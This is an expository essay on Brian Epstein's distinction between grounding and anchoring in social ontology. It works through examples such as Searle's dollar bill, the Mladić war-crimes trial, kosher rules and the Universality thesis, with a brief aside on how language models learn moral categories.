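# Grounding and anchoring of social facts, and what a language model learns when it learns moral categories

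## Two questions about any social fact

Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of social things, such as money, marriage, law, corporations and crowds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018), Brian Epstein, a philosopher at Tufts University, divides the field into two inquiries. In the first, philosophers study what something must be like to belong to a social category. For example, they might study what makes an act an animal sacrifice rather than a ritual slaughter, which can look much the same. In the second, they study what in the world set up the category with those boundaries. Epstein calls the relation studied in the first inquiry grounding and the one studied in the second anchoring.

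The usual example is a dollar bill nicknamed Billy. What makes Billy a dollar? In the simplified case that philosophers use, Billy is a dollar because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, the agency that prints US paper money, issued it. But Hasbro, the company behind the board game Monopoly, prints bills too, and those are not dollars. Why, then, is being issued by the Bureau the condition for being a dollar? Katherine Hawley (2016), in *Comments on Brian Epstein's The Ant Trap*, holds that this is not a brute fact and seems to need its own explanation. The best-known explanation comes from the American philosopher John Searle. On his theory, Americans collectively accept that the Bureau's bills are dollars, but do not accept this about Hasbro's.

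Billy's origin is a fact about Billy, but the acceptance is a fact about a few hundred million people. Hardly any of them will ever see Billy, and what they accept is about bills in general.

### Grounds

A fact, as the term is used here, is a part of the world that a true sentence reports. The sentence "Billy is a dollar" reports the fact that Billy is a dollar, which would hold even if nobody ever uttered the sentence.

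A ground is a fact that makes another fact hold without causing it. A full ground is enough on its own, while a partial ground is part of what is enough. The fact that Billy is a bill, with the right make-up and appearance, is only a partial ground of the fact that Billy is a dollar, since Hasbro makes bills that are not dollars. The fact that Billy came from the Bureau is also only a partial ground, since the Bureau could print a leaflet for visitors, which would not be a dollar. In the simplified case, the two facts together are a full ground. *Brian Epstein's radical metaphysics* (2017) recounts Epstein's own example of a partial ground, in which the fact that Bob and Jane ran down Howe Street partially grounds the fact that the mob did.

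Grounding a fact is different from causing it. An order for new notes and a worker who loaded the press are among the causes that brought Billy into existence and gave it its history. Grounding connects that history to Billy's status. Once Billy is a bill with that origin, nothing further has to happen for it to be a dollar. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the Battle of the Somme as part of the First World War, and the forming of the Triple Alliance decades earlier as only a cause of it.

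Hawley suggests that we can tell causes from grounds by timing, since a cause comes before its effect while grounds hold at the same time as what they ground. Billy is hard to classify by this test because the Bureau issued it in the past. Epstein's footprint example raises the same problem, since a mark is a footprint only if a foot made it, which also happened in the past. Some philosophers deny that past events can ground present facts. They could still say that Billy now has the property of having come from the Bureau, and treat that present fact as the ground.

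### Frame principles and anchors

Dollars are a social kind, which is to say a category that exists or matters because of what people do or think. A grounding condition is what something must be like to fall under a category, and for dollars, in the simplified case, it is being a bill from the Bureau. A frame principle is a general statement of what grounds what for the category:

*For every z, the fact that z is a bill from the Bureau grounds the fact that z is a dollar.*

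This is stronger than the statement that every bill from the Bureau is a dollar. Every piece of paper in a certain drawer might happen to be a dollar, but being in the drawer would not make it one. A frame principle has to give the reason a thing belongs to the category, so a generalization that is true only by coincidence is not enough.

Readers of Epstein's work have found it hard to distinguish the condition from the principle, and *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola, and Hindriks* (Epstein 2018) clarifies the terms. The condition is the requirement alone (being a bill from the Bureau). The principle is the whole statement that links the requirement to the category. Neither defines the word "dollar" or mentions Billy. Billy meets the requirement because of its history.

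An anchor is a fact that gives a category its grounding conditions. On Searle's theory, the anchor for dollars is collective acceptance. A private decision is not enough. In an example from *What is anchor individualism?*, one person decides that university presidents now have the power to marry couples, but the presidents do not gain that power. Giving it to them would require a valid act of legislation and wide recognition that the act was legitimate.

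Philosophers disagree about what anchors are like. Epstein (2014), in *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?*, illustrates the disagreement with the old rule that the first person to occupy empty land owns it. David Hume thought that such a rule is a convention, put in place by people's shared belief that the practice benefits them all. For Searle, each member of the community must have an attitude of the form "we accept this". Epstein thinks that different social kinds have different sorts of anchor. On any of these views, though, a farmer owns a field because the farmer occupied it first, not because the shared attitudes pick out the farmer as its owner.

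Anchors can vary while the objects people categorize stay the same. In *What Is Individualism in Social Ontology?*, Epstein (2014) describes a town where large blue plastic cans on the sidewalk are recycling bins, and neighbours scowl at anyone who puts the wrong rubbish in them. He also imagines another community that accepts and regularly follows a different principle, under which recycling bins are small green metal cans. A blue can moved from the town to this second community would keep its colour and size, but it would not be a recycling bin under that community's principle.

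Philosophers often make such comparisons using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In a world where a forger printed Billy in a cellar, Billy is not a dollar. In a world where the Bureau printed Billy but Americans had only ever accepted silver coin as money, it is natural to say that Billy is not a dollar either. The first case changes only Billy's history, while the second changes the condition for being a dollar. Epstein thinks these are different kinds of change, but Hawley and another philosopher, Jonathan Schaffer, reply that anchors are just a further kind of ground.

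In *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, Francesco Guala raises a different objection, that the distinction is ambiguous between tokens (single items, such as Billy) and types (categories, such as dollars). Indeed, "what makes this a dollar?" can be a request for Billy's history or for the rule about bills. Asking about Billy and about the condition separately removes the ambiguity from the question, though it may not remove it from the theory.

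The dollar is what Hawley calls a toy example, without the complications of real money. The Federal Reserve puts real notes into circulation, and most dollars exist only as entries in bank accounts. Epstein chose the case "merely as an example for illustration", because readers already knew it from Searle, and endorses neither Searle's rule for dollars nor the theory that collective acceptance anchors them. Other categories have much messier anchors. According to Epstein's *Anchoring versus Grounding* (2019), those for war criminals include treaties, past verdicts and the customs of states.

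### Where the distinction came from

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argued that institutions rest on constitutive rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For dollars, X is a bill from the Bureau, Y is a dollar and C is the United States. A rule holds in a community when its members collectively accept it. Searle's theory therefore answers both questions about Billy. Billy is a dollar because it fits the X part of the rule, and fitting the X part makes it a dollar because people accept the rule. These answers work together in the theory, and a reader can easily mistake them for one.

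Epstein separated the two questions. The 2014 paper on individualism introduced the term "anchoring" and replaced Searle's "constitutive rule" with the broader "frame principle", so that the scheme would also cover Hume's conventions and the laws in H.L.A. Hart's legal philosophy. Epstein (2015) set out the full framework in *The Ant Trap* and used it to criticise a widespread assumption in the social sciences, that individual people make up society much as ants make up a colony. Epstein thinks that this picture puts people too near the centre, and that better data or modelling will not help social scientists much while they misunderstand what social facts depend on.

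The slogan "individuals make society" can mean that individuals make up society, as players make up a football team, or that they produce it, as a baker makes bread. Ontological individualism, the first view, holds that facts about individual people exhaustively ground all social facts. Epstein associates it with John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper. Anchor individualism, the second view, holds that facts about individual people exhaustively anchor the conditions for social facts. Searle's theory is a clear example, because every anchor in it is a set of attitudes in people's heads. Epstein argues that theorists had conflated the two views, partly because both seem to offer the same reassurance that society is only people and so nothing mysterious.

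It is easy to accept the second thesis about the dollar and reject the first. If Searle is right about the anchor, individual people's attitudes have settled what it takes to be a dollar, so anchor individualism is true of dollars. But the conditions they have settled on concern paper, ink and a printing press. Hawley points out that Billy's grounds include people, since somebody at the Bureau had to handle the sheet. But people are only part of those grounds, and ontological individualism requires them to be the whole.

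A standard way to test the thesis is to compare two possible worlds whose people are exactly alike. If facts about individuals fix all the social facts, the two worlds must have the same social facts too. But in one of them, damp might have destroyed a dollar bill in a sealed vault that nobody will ever open again. That world would contain one dollar fewer, even though its people always think and do the same things as the people in the other.

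An ontological individualist could answer that the contents of a vault are facts about the person who owns it. Epstein allows some room for this, because trade requires goods and a sensible individualist will want to count what people have among the facts about them. But the individualist has to limit what counts as a fact about a person. Every reader lives in a world where Spain has a certain level of debt, and if that counts as a fact about the reader, individualism no longer excludes anything.

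Treating the anchors as additional grounds would not help the ontological individualist either. People's attitudes would then be part of what makes Billy a dollar, but so would the paper. Epstein makes the point with the recycling bin, which is heavy and made of plastic, whereas attitudes have no weight.

Groups of people should be the best case for ontological individualism, and the members of a mob plausibly do ground the facts about the mob. But Epstein argues that the nine justices of the US Supreme Court do not determine the Court's powers, or even who its members are, although the justices seem to ground the facts about the Court, with the Constitution and the laws as anchors. For Hawley, cases like these also make the distinction between grounding and anchoring politically useful, because the people who anchor a status need not be the people who have it. Some groups create themselves,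 but outsiders can also impose a status on people who never agreed to it.

### Dollars and the word "dollar"

We can ask two similar questions about a word like "dollar": what it means, and what gave it that meaning. Epstein uses this comparison to explain anchoring but warns that anchoring a social kind is not the same as giving a word its meaning, since some social kinds have no word, including some that social scientists have had to discover. The facts about use that settle what a word refers to are meaning-fixing facts, which are distinct from anchors. If Americans dropped the word "dollar" tomorrow and said only "buck", the meaning-fixing facts would change, but the condition that Billy has to meet would stay the same.

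This matters for a system that learns moral words from text. Text describes acts, including who lied, who got hurt and who had agreed to what. It also records how people use moral words, including whom they call cruel, which excuses they accept and how they argue about disputed cases. A system trained on both kinds of information could answer familiar moral questions correctly by relying on either, so we cannot tell from its correct answers alone which it has learned.

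## Working out the grounds and the anchors of a social fact

Billy is an easy case because philosophers have simplified both its grounds and its anchor. With most social facts we have to find the grounds and anchors ourselves, and it helps to go in order. An example is the fact that Chiara and Marco, an imaginary couple, are married under Italian law.

1. Choose one fact and put it in a full sentence. "Marriage" is only a topic, while "Chiara and Marco are married under Italian law" reports a fact.
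2. Set its causes aside. A friend introduced the couple and their jobs kept them in the same city, but neither of those is part of what their being married consists in.
3. List facts that together would be enough to make it hold. Past facts belong on the list, as they did for the footprint. Chiara and Marco are married today partly because they said "Sì, lo voglio" in front of an official some years ago.
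4. Generalise. Take out Chiara and Marco and ask what any two people would have to have done. The answer is the grounding condition.
5. Ask what puts that condition in place. The facts that do so are the anchors.

Listing the grounds usually takes several attempts. One way to check a list is to look for a case that fits it but is not a marriage. Two actors can say the words on stage while a registrar watches from the audience, so the official has to be acting as an official. A man who already has a wife can say the words at the town hall, so both people have to be unmarried beforehand. There can also be more than one way to meet a condition. Italian law, for example, recognises some church weddings as well as ceremonies at the town hall.

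To check whether something is an anchor, we vary it and keep what the couple did the same. If the Italian parliament had set the minimum age at thirty, the same ceremony would not have married two people of twenty-five, so what parliament enacted is among the anchors. A change in wedding dress fashions would not affect the condition for being married, so those fashions are not an anchor. Epstein (2025) recommends this sort of check in *Social Ontology*, a short book with the same title as the encyclopedia entry.

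### The trial of Ratko Mladić

Ratko Mladić commanded the Bosnian Serb army in the war of 1992 to 1995, and a United Nations tribunal in The Hague convicted him in 2017 of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Epstein asks the reader to act as the judge and imagines a defence, using arguments that lawyers might make rather than the trial record. The prosecution holds that Mladić is a war criminal because, among other atrocities, he ordered the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995. Some of the defence's replies (G) deny that he meets the conditions for being a war criminal, while others (WC) dispute what the conditions are.

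| Mladić does not meet the conditions | The conditions are not what the prosecution thinks |
|---|---|
| G1. No massacre took place at Srebrenica in 1995. | WC1. Carrying out such a massacre is not a war crime. |
| G2. Mladić did not order it. | WC2. Ordering such a massacre is not a war crime. |
| G3. He was a soldier obeying his superiors. | WC3. What a soldier does on orders from above is not a war crime. |
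| G4. His acts fall outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. | WC4. An act is a war crime only if some war crimes tribunal has jurisdiction over it. |
| G5. Yugoslavia was not a state in 1995. | WC5. An act is a war crime only if it benefits a state. |
| G6. Yugoslavia was not at war in 1995. | WC6. An act is a war crime only if it takes place in a war. |
| G7. Armed conflicts do not exist. | |

Most of the G claims would not help Mladić on their own. Obeying his superiors (G3) would clear him only if obedience is an excuse (WC3), and whether Yugoslavia was at war (G6) matters only if war crimes require a war (WC6). But if there was no massacre, or if Mladić did not order it, this part of the charge fails regardless of the law on orders or jurisdiction. The defence would need WC1 or WC2 only if it lost on those points.

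Sorting the claims by how general they are, or by whether a lawyer would call them questions of fact or questions of law, does not separate claims about what a condition is from claims about whether anything meets it. "Armed conflicts do not exist" (G7) is about as general as a claim can be, but it concerns whether anything meets a condition. G4 concerns whether Mladić's acts meet a condition, although a court would normally treat jurisdiction as a question of law.

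The fact to analyse is that Mladić is a war criminal. His military training and the break-up of Yugoslavia are among the causes of what he did, so we leave them out of the grounds. The war is harder to classify because it gave him the opportunity but is also part of what makes the killings war crimes. We therefore count it as a ground, along with the facts that he gave the order and that his troops carried it out. The general condition is roughly that a person is a war criminal if they ordered or carried out a massacre of this sort in an armed conflict. Other war criminals tortured prisoners or looted towns, so the full condition includes many alternatives.

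Epstein names the anchors that made this the condition: customary practices, past case law, jury decisions, administrative rules, the enactment of statutes and treaties, national laws around the world, and internationally recognised human rights. Most of the grounds in Mladić's case date from the 1990s, but the anchors are spread over a much longer time. The Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the treatment of prisoners, the wounded and civilians in war, date from 1949. Guala traces the category back further, through the Hague convention of 1899 to the trial of the commander Peter von Hagenbach in 1474. Hagenbach's troops had murdered, raped and pillaged in the town of Breisach. An ad hoc court of the Holy Roman Empire convicted him and rejected his plea that he had only followed orders.

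To settle WC3, a judge would have to look into history of this kind. Witnesses and intercepted messages can show whether Mladić was obeying his superiors, but not whether obedience excuses him. To decide that, the judge has to weigh past verdicts, treaties and the practice of states against each other, because one verdict from the fifteenth century settles very little.

### Where to look for anchors

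Lawyers already know where to look. For categories outside the law, we need some idea of what an anchor could be.

The simplest idea is that everybody's agreement anchors a social fact. Epstein tests this on property by imagining a community that meets and accepts that whoever first walks around an unclaimed acre may keep others off it. Nobody defends this as a theory of real property, since none of us has ever signed such an agreement. Even a real agreement might not be enough. If our ancestors had signed one, but everybody had since forgotten it and lived by other rules, it is hard to see how it could still determine what ownership requires today. Agreement also seems an unlikely anchor for racial categories, which plausibly came out of conflict.

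On Hume's account, people can form a convention through shared beliefs alone, without meeting. The philosopher David Lewis gave a more exact account in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, people follow a convention when nearly all of them act in a certain way, expect the others to do the same, and prefer to do so as long as the others do, although some other way would have served as well. Driving on the left is a standard example. To find an anchor of this kind, we would look for regular behaviour and the expectations that keep it regular. On Searle's theory, we would look for an attitude of collective acceptance, which people could have before there was any regular behaviour. They might accept a currency, for example, before anybody had spent it.

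Hume and Searle each propose a single way of anchoring, while Epstein allows for many, called anchoring schemas. A schema is a general pattern that links facts of a certain type, the anchors, to conditions of a certain type. Epstein illustrates the idea with the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius. Around 1500, Aldus commissioned a slanted typeface, the Aldino, from the punchcutter Francesco Griffo, and also began to print classics in volumes small enough to carry. Printers copied both many times, and the slanted style in general was later called "italic".

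These histories are similar, but the conditions for membership differ. Letters are in Aldino only if they descend by copying from Griffo's punches, so an identical alphabet designed independently would not count. A pocket book must have the function of being easy to carry in a pocket but needs no particular ancestry, so a modern Penguin paperback qualifies. For italic, only the look matters. Epstein explains the differences by what the copied objects had in common. Printers repeatedly invented the pocket book to meet the same need. Slanted letters have served many purposes, from saving space to adding emphasis, and have only their look in common.

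The philosopher Ruth Millikan doubts that a shared function is enough to unify a category. Objects from separate lines of copying might do the same job and be alike in nothing else, in which case we could not learn about some by studying others. Epstein replies that people treat objects according to the job they do, which tends to make the objects alike in further ways, and that no schema works in all circumstances anyway. This seems reasonable, but the printing examples are weaker evidence that there are many kinds of anchor than they first appear, because the anchors in all of them are facts about families of copied objects. The condition varies most in these examples, so examples that hold it steady would better show that anchors vary.

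### Food taboos

A pork chop is unkosher because it came from a pig, and a beef steak can be unkosher because of how the butcher killed the cow. These facts are grounds. On one account, the anchors are the text of the Torah and centuries of rabbinic rulings, while on a believer's account the anchor is God's command. Epstein, in *Replies to Guala and Gallotti* (2016), notes that the grounds are the same either way. An atheist anthropologist and an Orthodox butcher could therefore sort every item in a shop the same way and still disagree about where the rules came from.

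Dog meat is taboo in the United States. The condition has the same general form, since it depends on which animal the meat came from. But no scripture lists the animals Americans find disgusting, and they didn't need a ruling to avoid dog. The likely anchors are upbringing, disgust, and the reaction a host could expect after serving dog.

A society without writing could have rules that match the kosher ones exactly. Its members would refuse the same animals and slaughter the others in the same way. No text could anchor these rules, but perhaps the elders would anchor them by teaching them to children and shaming anybody who broke them. A visitor who only watched what people ate could not tell this society from an observant Jewish one.

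The difference would show when something new appeared, such as lab-grown pork. Rabbis could study the question, cite earlier rulings and issue a decision, which would help to settle the condition. In the society without writing, the condition would depend on what the elders taught and what their neighbours tolerated. Nobody has the authority to rule that dog meat is no longer disgusting to Americans, and a taboo of that sort fades only as habits change. So if we know the anchors, we know what would have to change for the condition to change. Epstein suggests that two categories with exactly the same members might even be distinct only because different facts anchor them.

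### Some common mistakes

A statute may give only part of the condition for a crime, though people outside the law often assume it gives the whole, and legislators are only some of the people who shape that condition. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute, for example, includes an explicitly incomplete list of violations of the laws or customs of war. Epstein thinks the claim that war crimes can happen only in a war (WC6) is probably false, though it sounds like a truism that some statute must settle, and that assessing it would require investigating customs, legal codes and earlier decisions. Even if WC6 is false, the armed conflict is still among the grounds in Mladić's case, because a fact can be part of what is enough to make one person a war criminal without being necessary for every war criminal.

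People can also easily mistake a cause of the anchors for an anchor. In 1672 the German jurist Samuel von Pufendorf argued that property arises from tacit agreements, together with God's grant of the earth to humankind. He also explained why people made these agreements. For example, he said that nations began to make pacts about who controlled which parts of the sea once they had warships. On Epstein's reading, the pacts are anchors, while the warships are only one cause of the pacts. We can check this by imagining that nations had built the warships but made no pacts. On Pufendorf's theory, no nation would then own any part of the sea. The conditions for owning it would be the same as they are now if nations had made the same pacts to protect their fisheries instead.

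The same practice can supply both grounds and anchors. When guests at a wedding in Naples dance a tarantella, a southern Italian folk dance, their steps ground the fact that they are dancing a tarantella. Generations of dancers, rather than a legislator, settled which steps make a tarantella by dancing it, and the guests are carrying on that practice. Their dancing therefore grounds a fact about that evening and is also a very small part of what anchors the condition for being a tarantella. This is not paradoxical as long as we specify what the dancing grounds and what it anchors.

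Epstein discusses a court case with a similar structure. In *Mabo* (1992), the High Court of Australia accepted that the Meriam people could hold title to land on Mer Island, where they had lived since before British colonisation. The judges considered the islanders' long-standing customs about who should live where. Among the Meriam, those customs plausibly anchor what it takes for a plot to belong to somebody, but in Australian law they are among the grounds of native title, because the court required the claimants to have had a settled system of land tenure.

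Hawley finds a different source of confusion in the phrase "grounding facts". It can mean facts that ground other facts, such as the fact that Billy came from the Bureau. It can also mean facts about what grounds what, such as the fact that Billy's coming from the Bureau makes it a dollar. The ambiguity carries over to "grounding conditions", and from there to frame principles. In the trial, "Mladić ordered the massacre" is a grounding fact in the first sense, and "his ordering it makes him a war criminal" is one in the second. If it is unclear which sense somebody means, we can ask what evidence would establish the fact. A witness to the order could help establish that Mladić gave it, but not that giving it is a war crime.

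### Dollars, money and Guala's objection

The analysis can go wrong at the start if we choose a fact about the wrong category, and this is the most useful part of Guala's objection. In Searle's rule, bills from the Bureau count as money in the United States. Guala points out that this is the condition for being a dollar, not for being money. Cowrie shells and cigarettes have both been money, and the Bureau issued neither. Economists usually define money by its use to pay for things, store value and keep accounts. "Billy is a dollar" and "Billy is money" therefore express different facts with different grounds. If hyperinflation drove Americans to trade in cigarettes, Billy would still be a dollar but might no longer be money.

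Guala says the mistake is confusing tokens with types. On this view, money is a type, with no date or place, while the dollar is a token of it, because it began at a certain time and will eventually end. Likewise, marriage in general is a type, and marriage under Italian law is a token. Guala thinks conservatives relied on this confusion when they argued that same-sex unions could not be marriages. A union might fail the conditions in a country's legal code and still be a marriage in the general sense.

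Epstein replies that Guala has misapplied the terms "type" and "token". The row of letters "a a b a b" contains five tokens, three of the type "a" and two of the type "b", and all five are also tokens of the type "Roman letter". Similarly, a bill in somebody's wallet is a token of the type "dollar", of the type "money" and perhaps of the type "dollar printed in 1993". The dollar can have a history and still be a type, because the conditions for belonging to a type can concern history just as they can concern shape. If the dollar were itself a token, the bill would be a small piece of one enormous object scattered across the world, rather than an example of a dollar.

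Epstein is right about the terminology, but little depends on it. Guala had already said that a distinction between more and less general types would work equally well, and Epstein agrees that Searle's wording blurs dollars with money. Both would tell us to settle which category we are asking about before listing any grounds.

Guala and Epstein disagree about whether there is one kind of anchor or many. Guala hopes for a single account at each level of generality, in which particular institutions such as the dollar hold together because they help people predict each other's behaviour and coordinate. He thinks even "war criminal" fits this account, since once Mladić has the label we can predict that he will avoid New York and will not run for president. But a category can be useful for prediction even if that usefulness did not set its conditions. If soldiers who obey orders are not exempt,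 we need verdicts and treaties to explain why, because the label's usefulness for predicting Mladić's travel does not explain it. Epstein also doubts that all the world's forms of marriage solve the same problem. It seems safer to start by assuming that anchors vary, because someone who expects only one kind may not look for others.

### Why some categories stick out

There are endless ways to group things, and every grouping has conditions for membership. Epstein's 2025 book gives the example of a "schrestaurant", which is anything that is a restaurant, a cat or a silver salad fork. The conditions for being a schrestaurant are clear, but the category plays no part in anyone's life. Restaurants, in Epstein's phrase, "metaphysically stick out". In this restatement, anchors are the facts that make one grouping stick out from the others.

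Two groupings with nearly the same members illustrate the idea. One contains everybody who ordered a massacre in a war, and the other contains only those who did so without orders from above. If Mladić was obeying his superiors, he belongs only to the first. Both groupings have definite conditions for membership, so the judge cannot choose between them by examining Mladić more closely. The judge has to find out which one custom, case law and treaties have singled out.

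Epstein also distinguishes two senses in which a category can be socially constructed. A category is *socially anchored* if it stands out because of social factors, in a non-causal sense of "because". It is *socially constituted* if social factors are part of its real definition, the account of what it is to belong to the category. The philosopher Sally Haslanger had defined "constitutive construction" in the second sense. Epstein objects that this describes the product of social construction but leaves out what produced it.

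Ownership in the imaginary community that agreed about walking round an acre is socially anchored, since the agreement makes it stick out. But on the simplest definition it is not socially constituted, because that definition mentions only a person, some land and a walk. (The anchors might belong in the definition too, a question on which the book stays neutral.)

Epstein deliberately leaves open what "sticking out" means. It might mean that the category exists, that people have a name for it, that it comes with binding norms, or that it helps to explain things. Leaving it open makes theories easier to compare. Michael Hardimon defines races by ancestry, visible features and geographical origin, whereas Katharine Jenkins defines them by the constraints and opportunities that people face. Both think that racial categories stick out because they help to explain things, but for Hardimon the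 patterns that make them explanatory are biological, and for Jenkins they are largely social.

### Does every social category have anchors?

In a review of the book, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2026) objects that for some social categories, nothing is left to investigate once we have the definition. Ludwig takes "sticks out" to mean "exists", and takes a category to exist if it has at least one member. With property, there are still two things to investigate, because a community has to adopt a rule about land and then somebody has to walk around a plot.

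Group belief is different. Suppose, for simplicity, that a group believes something when it is the official position of the members who run the group. Ludwig answers that group belief then exists because some groups have official positions. Its existence follows from the definition and the facts about those groups, and no further facts seem to be needed to set up the category. Similarly, once we know what a planet is, we need only find one to show that planets exist. Defining group belief by its role in a group's activity does not change the result, because group beliefs then exist as soon as something plays that role.

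Part of this depends on how Ludwig reads "exists". If a parliament creates a new offence and nobody ever commits it, the category has no members, but the enactment has still settled what would count as committing it. So it is fairer to ask the original question of what makes these the conditions for membership.

That question has an answer for planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that requires a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood of other objects, so Pluto stopped counting as one. The vote changed nothing about Pluto itself. It is most natural to say that the astronomers changed what the word "planet" applies to, which makes their vote a meaning-fixing fact and not an anchor.

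Group belief is a harder case. Suppose that many cashiers at McDonald's know that customers are unhappy about soggy fries, but nobody senior does. Does McDonald's know? In law, it seemed that a company knew something only if its senior officials did. Some companies exploited this by keeping senior staff ignorant of fraud, so judges changed the condition. These rulings look like anchors. Ludwig accepts that judges can shape legal categories, but says this is because those categories are *status functions*, roles that a thing can play only if people collectively accept it as playing them. Ordinary group belief does not seem to need such acceptance. It would be strange if a court could change what McDonald's knows, in the everyday sense, by ruling on fraud.

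Epstein suggested in 2016 that the anchors for group attitudes might include the role these attitudes play in what groups do. The role can be an anchor only if it explains why some other condition, such as having an official position, is the condition for group belief. If group belief is just playing that role, the role is the condition itself, and we still have no anchor. The 2025 book leaves both possibilities open.

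Ludwig's objection therefore counts against the idea that every social category has anchors. It does not affect war criminals, dollars or unkosher food, because we can easily describe other practices that would have set different conditions for them. It is harder to describe a change in practice that would alter the condition for group belief without just changing what we mean by "belief". Until somebody describes one, it remains possible that group belief has no anchor.

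## Testing whether a social fact survives without the practices behind it

We checked whether parliament's enactments were an anchor for Italian marriage by imagining that parliament had enacted something else. A more drastic test removes the practices that set the condition for a social fact, without replacing them. We keep the person or thing exactly as it is, including its history, and ask whether the social fact still holds.

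In Mladić's case, we would keep the war, the order and the killings, but take away the Geneva Conventions, the tribunals with their verdicts, and the customs of states. Epstein thinks that Mladić would still be a war criminal, and calls the general thesis Universality:

*Suppose that facts A1 to An in the actual world anchor the grounding conditions for being a K. Then something can be a K in another possible world even though none of A1 to An holds there, and no substitute anchors hold there either.*

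The test depends on the clause about substitutes, which Epstein puts in a footnote. In a world where states signed a similar treaty in Oslo instead of Geneva, people could be war criminals because that treaty set the condition for being one. That world lacks the Geneva Conventions, but it does not show that anyone can be a war criminal without practices of this sort.

The word "can" also matters, because universality does not imply that every social fact would hold everywhere. A condition may include a time or a place. Epstein's example is the insider trader, a category that dates from 1934 and covers only later trades, so somebody who traded on inside information in 1933 was not an insider trader.

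Epstein compares a category such as war criminal to a tool that people make in one place and can use anywhere. The context of anchoring is the situation whose practices set the conditions for belonging to the category. The context of obtaining is the situation in which we ask whether something meets those conditions.

### Why other times are not enough

In 1221 Genghis Khan ordered the slaughter of the people of Nishapur. Epstein puts the dead at over a million and counts Khan as a war criminal, because the conditions for being a war criminal apply to the past as well as the future. We can also sensibly ask whether Julius Caesar was one.

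Epstein accepts that these cases do not yet prove Universality. Khan lived in the actual world, which also includes the Geneva Conventions, though they came seven centuries later. Someone could therefore say that the Conventions are among the facts that make Khan a war criminal. As the footprint showed, facts at one time can help ground facts at another, and sometimes the grounds come later. If a woman had the eldest of her three daughters in 1990, that is a fact about 1990, but it depends on two later births.

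So Epstein imagines a world that matches ours until 1500, including Khan's order, and then ends, so it never has a twentieth century. Epstein also gives Khan a brother, Chuck, who commits similar atrocities but doesn't exist in the actual world. Chuck isn't part of our past, so that can't be why our treaties apply to him. If Chuck is a war criminal, then someone can be a war criminal in a world that never had our practices.

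A world that ends in 1500 ends too late, though, because it still includes the 1474 trial of Peter von Hagenbach, to which Guala traces the category. A world that ends in 1300 avoids this problem, as long as we also remove any older customs of war that could play the same role.

Epstein also considers a colony of pigs in a world that never had people. Epstein argues that the pigs would still be unkosher because they would still be pigs. (A believer would also have to imagine that God had given no command.) Similarly, the dogs in a world with only dogs would be "un-American food", Epstein's name for whatever is taboo to eat in the United States.

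Whether the pig example is convincing depends on what makes food unkosher. If the meat only has to come from a certain kind of animal, the pigs meet the condition. If food is unkosher only when a rule forbids it to somebody, they don't, because nobody is there to keep the rule. Khan's case is more convincing because the condition concerns what one person did to others, and the world that ends in 1300 contains all of those acts.

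Epstein also asks whether there were baristas in ancient Egypt. There presumably were not, but the question makes sense, and what it takes to be a barista is the same in ancient Egypt as in Italy. Because ancient Egypt is part of the actual past, however, the example does not show that there could be baristas in a world that never had cafés.

### Etic and emic description

Anthropologists distinguish *etic* description, which uses the observer's categories, from *emic* description, which uses those of the people being described. Asking whether Khan was a war criminal uses an etic category, while asking whether he broke the Mongols' own rules uses an emic one. As Raven (2024) points out in *Etic Theorizing Unanchored*, nobody before 1949 could have called Khan a war criminal and meant what we mean by it, but we can still call him one now.

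The table separates the world that supplies the conditions from the world that supplies the acts.

| | Context of obtaining: the actual world | Context of obtaining: a world that ends in 1300 |
|---|---|---|
| Context of anchoring: the actual world | Mladić is a war criminal. | Khan and Chuck are war criminals. |
| Context of anchoring: a world that ends in 1300 | Mladić is not a war criminal, since that world's practices set no condition for being one. | Khan and Chuck are not war criminals, since their own world's practices set no condition for being one. |

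The top left and bottom right cells are emic because their conditions and acts come from the same world. The other two are etic. Universality is a claim about the top right cell, and people can disagree about that cell while agreeing about the other three.

### Two readings of "had we had other practices"

Suppose that the court had accepted von Hagenbach's plea in 1474 and that every later tribunal and treaty had followed it, so that obeying orders always excused a soldier. Would a soldier who shot prisoners on orders then have been a war criminal? He would have been one by our conditions for being a war criminal, but not by the conditions those practices would have set. The two answers are compatible because they are answers to different questions.

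In *Social Inconsistency*, Brouwer (2022) compares changing the conditions to looking at one planet through several telescopes, and changing the facts to pointing one telescope at several planets. We can also change both at once.

In our check on Italian marriage, the imagined parliament set the condition. To test Universality, we keep our own condition and change the world we apply it to. Confusing the two tests makes Universality sound absurd, as though people in a world without treaties would have our category and could accuse Khan of falling under it.

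Raven makes the same point with a distinction from the philosophy of possibility. In a world where Socrates never existed, nobody could think or say anything about him in particular, but we can still truly say that he does not exist there. The statement is true *at* that world without being true *in* it. Likewise, "Khan is a war criminal" could be true at a world where nobody had the means to say it. Raven offers this only as a sketch of how rules could apply where nobody set them up, and thinks that anyone who applies our categories to such worlds has substantial work to do to explain this fully.

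### Hawley's objection and the case of money

Epstein lists Hawley among the philosophers who reject Universality, but says in the reply to Hawley that the two of them agree on almost everything about which worlds contain war criminals.

Hawley accepts that we can hold our anchors fixed and ask whether the emperor Caligula was a war criminal. But we can equally well use the anchors of the time, and then there were no war criminals before there was a law of war crimes. If both readings are legitimate, we can't conclude from the first that being a war criminal never depends on the practices around at the time. Many historians prefer the second reading, because they think it anachronistic to ask whether Caligula was a war criminal unless the question is whether he broke the laws of war of his own day.

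Hawley also objects that Epstein treats times and possible worlds differently. Epstein lets both grounds and anchors vary across possible worlds, as in the cases of the forged bill and the silver coin, but keeps our anchors fixed across times. Hawley's counterexample is that once humanity has died out, Billy will still be a bill from the Bureau, but it makes perfect sense to say that it will no longer be a dollar.

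Epstein replies that *The Ant Trap* discusses both readings, and that it concentrates on etic cases because only those can show that anchoring is not a kind of grounding. This reply addresses the complaint about balance better than the Billy example.

The reason Billy would stop being a dollar while Khan remains a war criminal may be that continuing acceptance is part of the condition for being money, and is therefore a ground. A cowrie shell stops being money when people stop paying with it, but economists do not have to change their definition of money. Epstein leaves room for this explanation. He asks whether function, features or history makes something a dollar, and complains that Schaffer's examples about dollars mix these up. If function matters, a fair test would keep people trading and remove only whatever made trade the condition for being a dollar.

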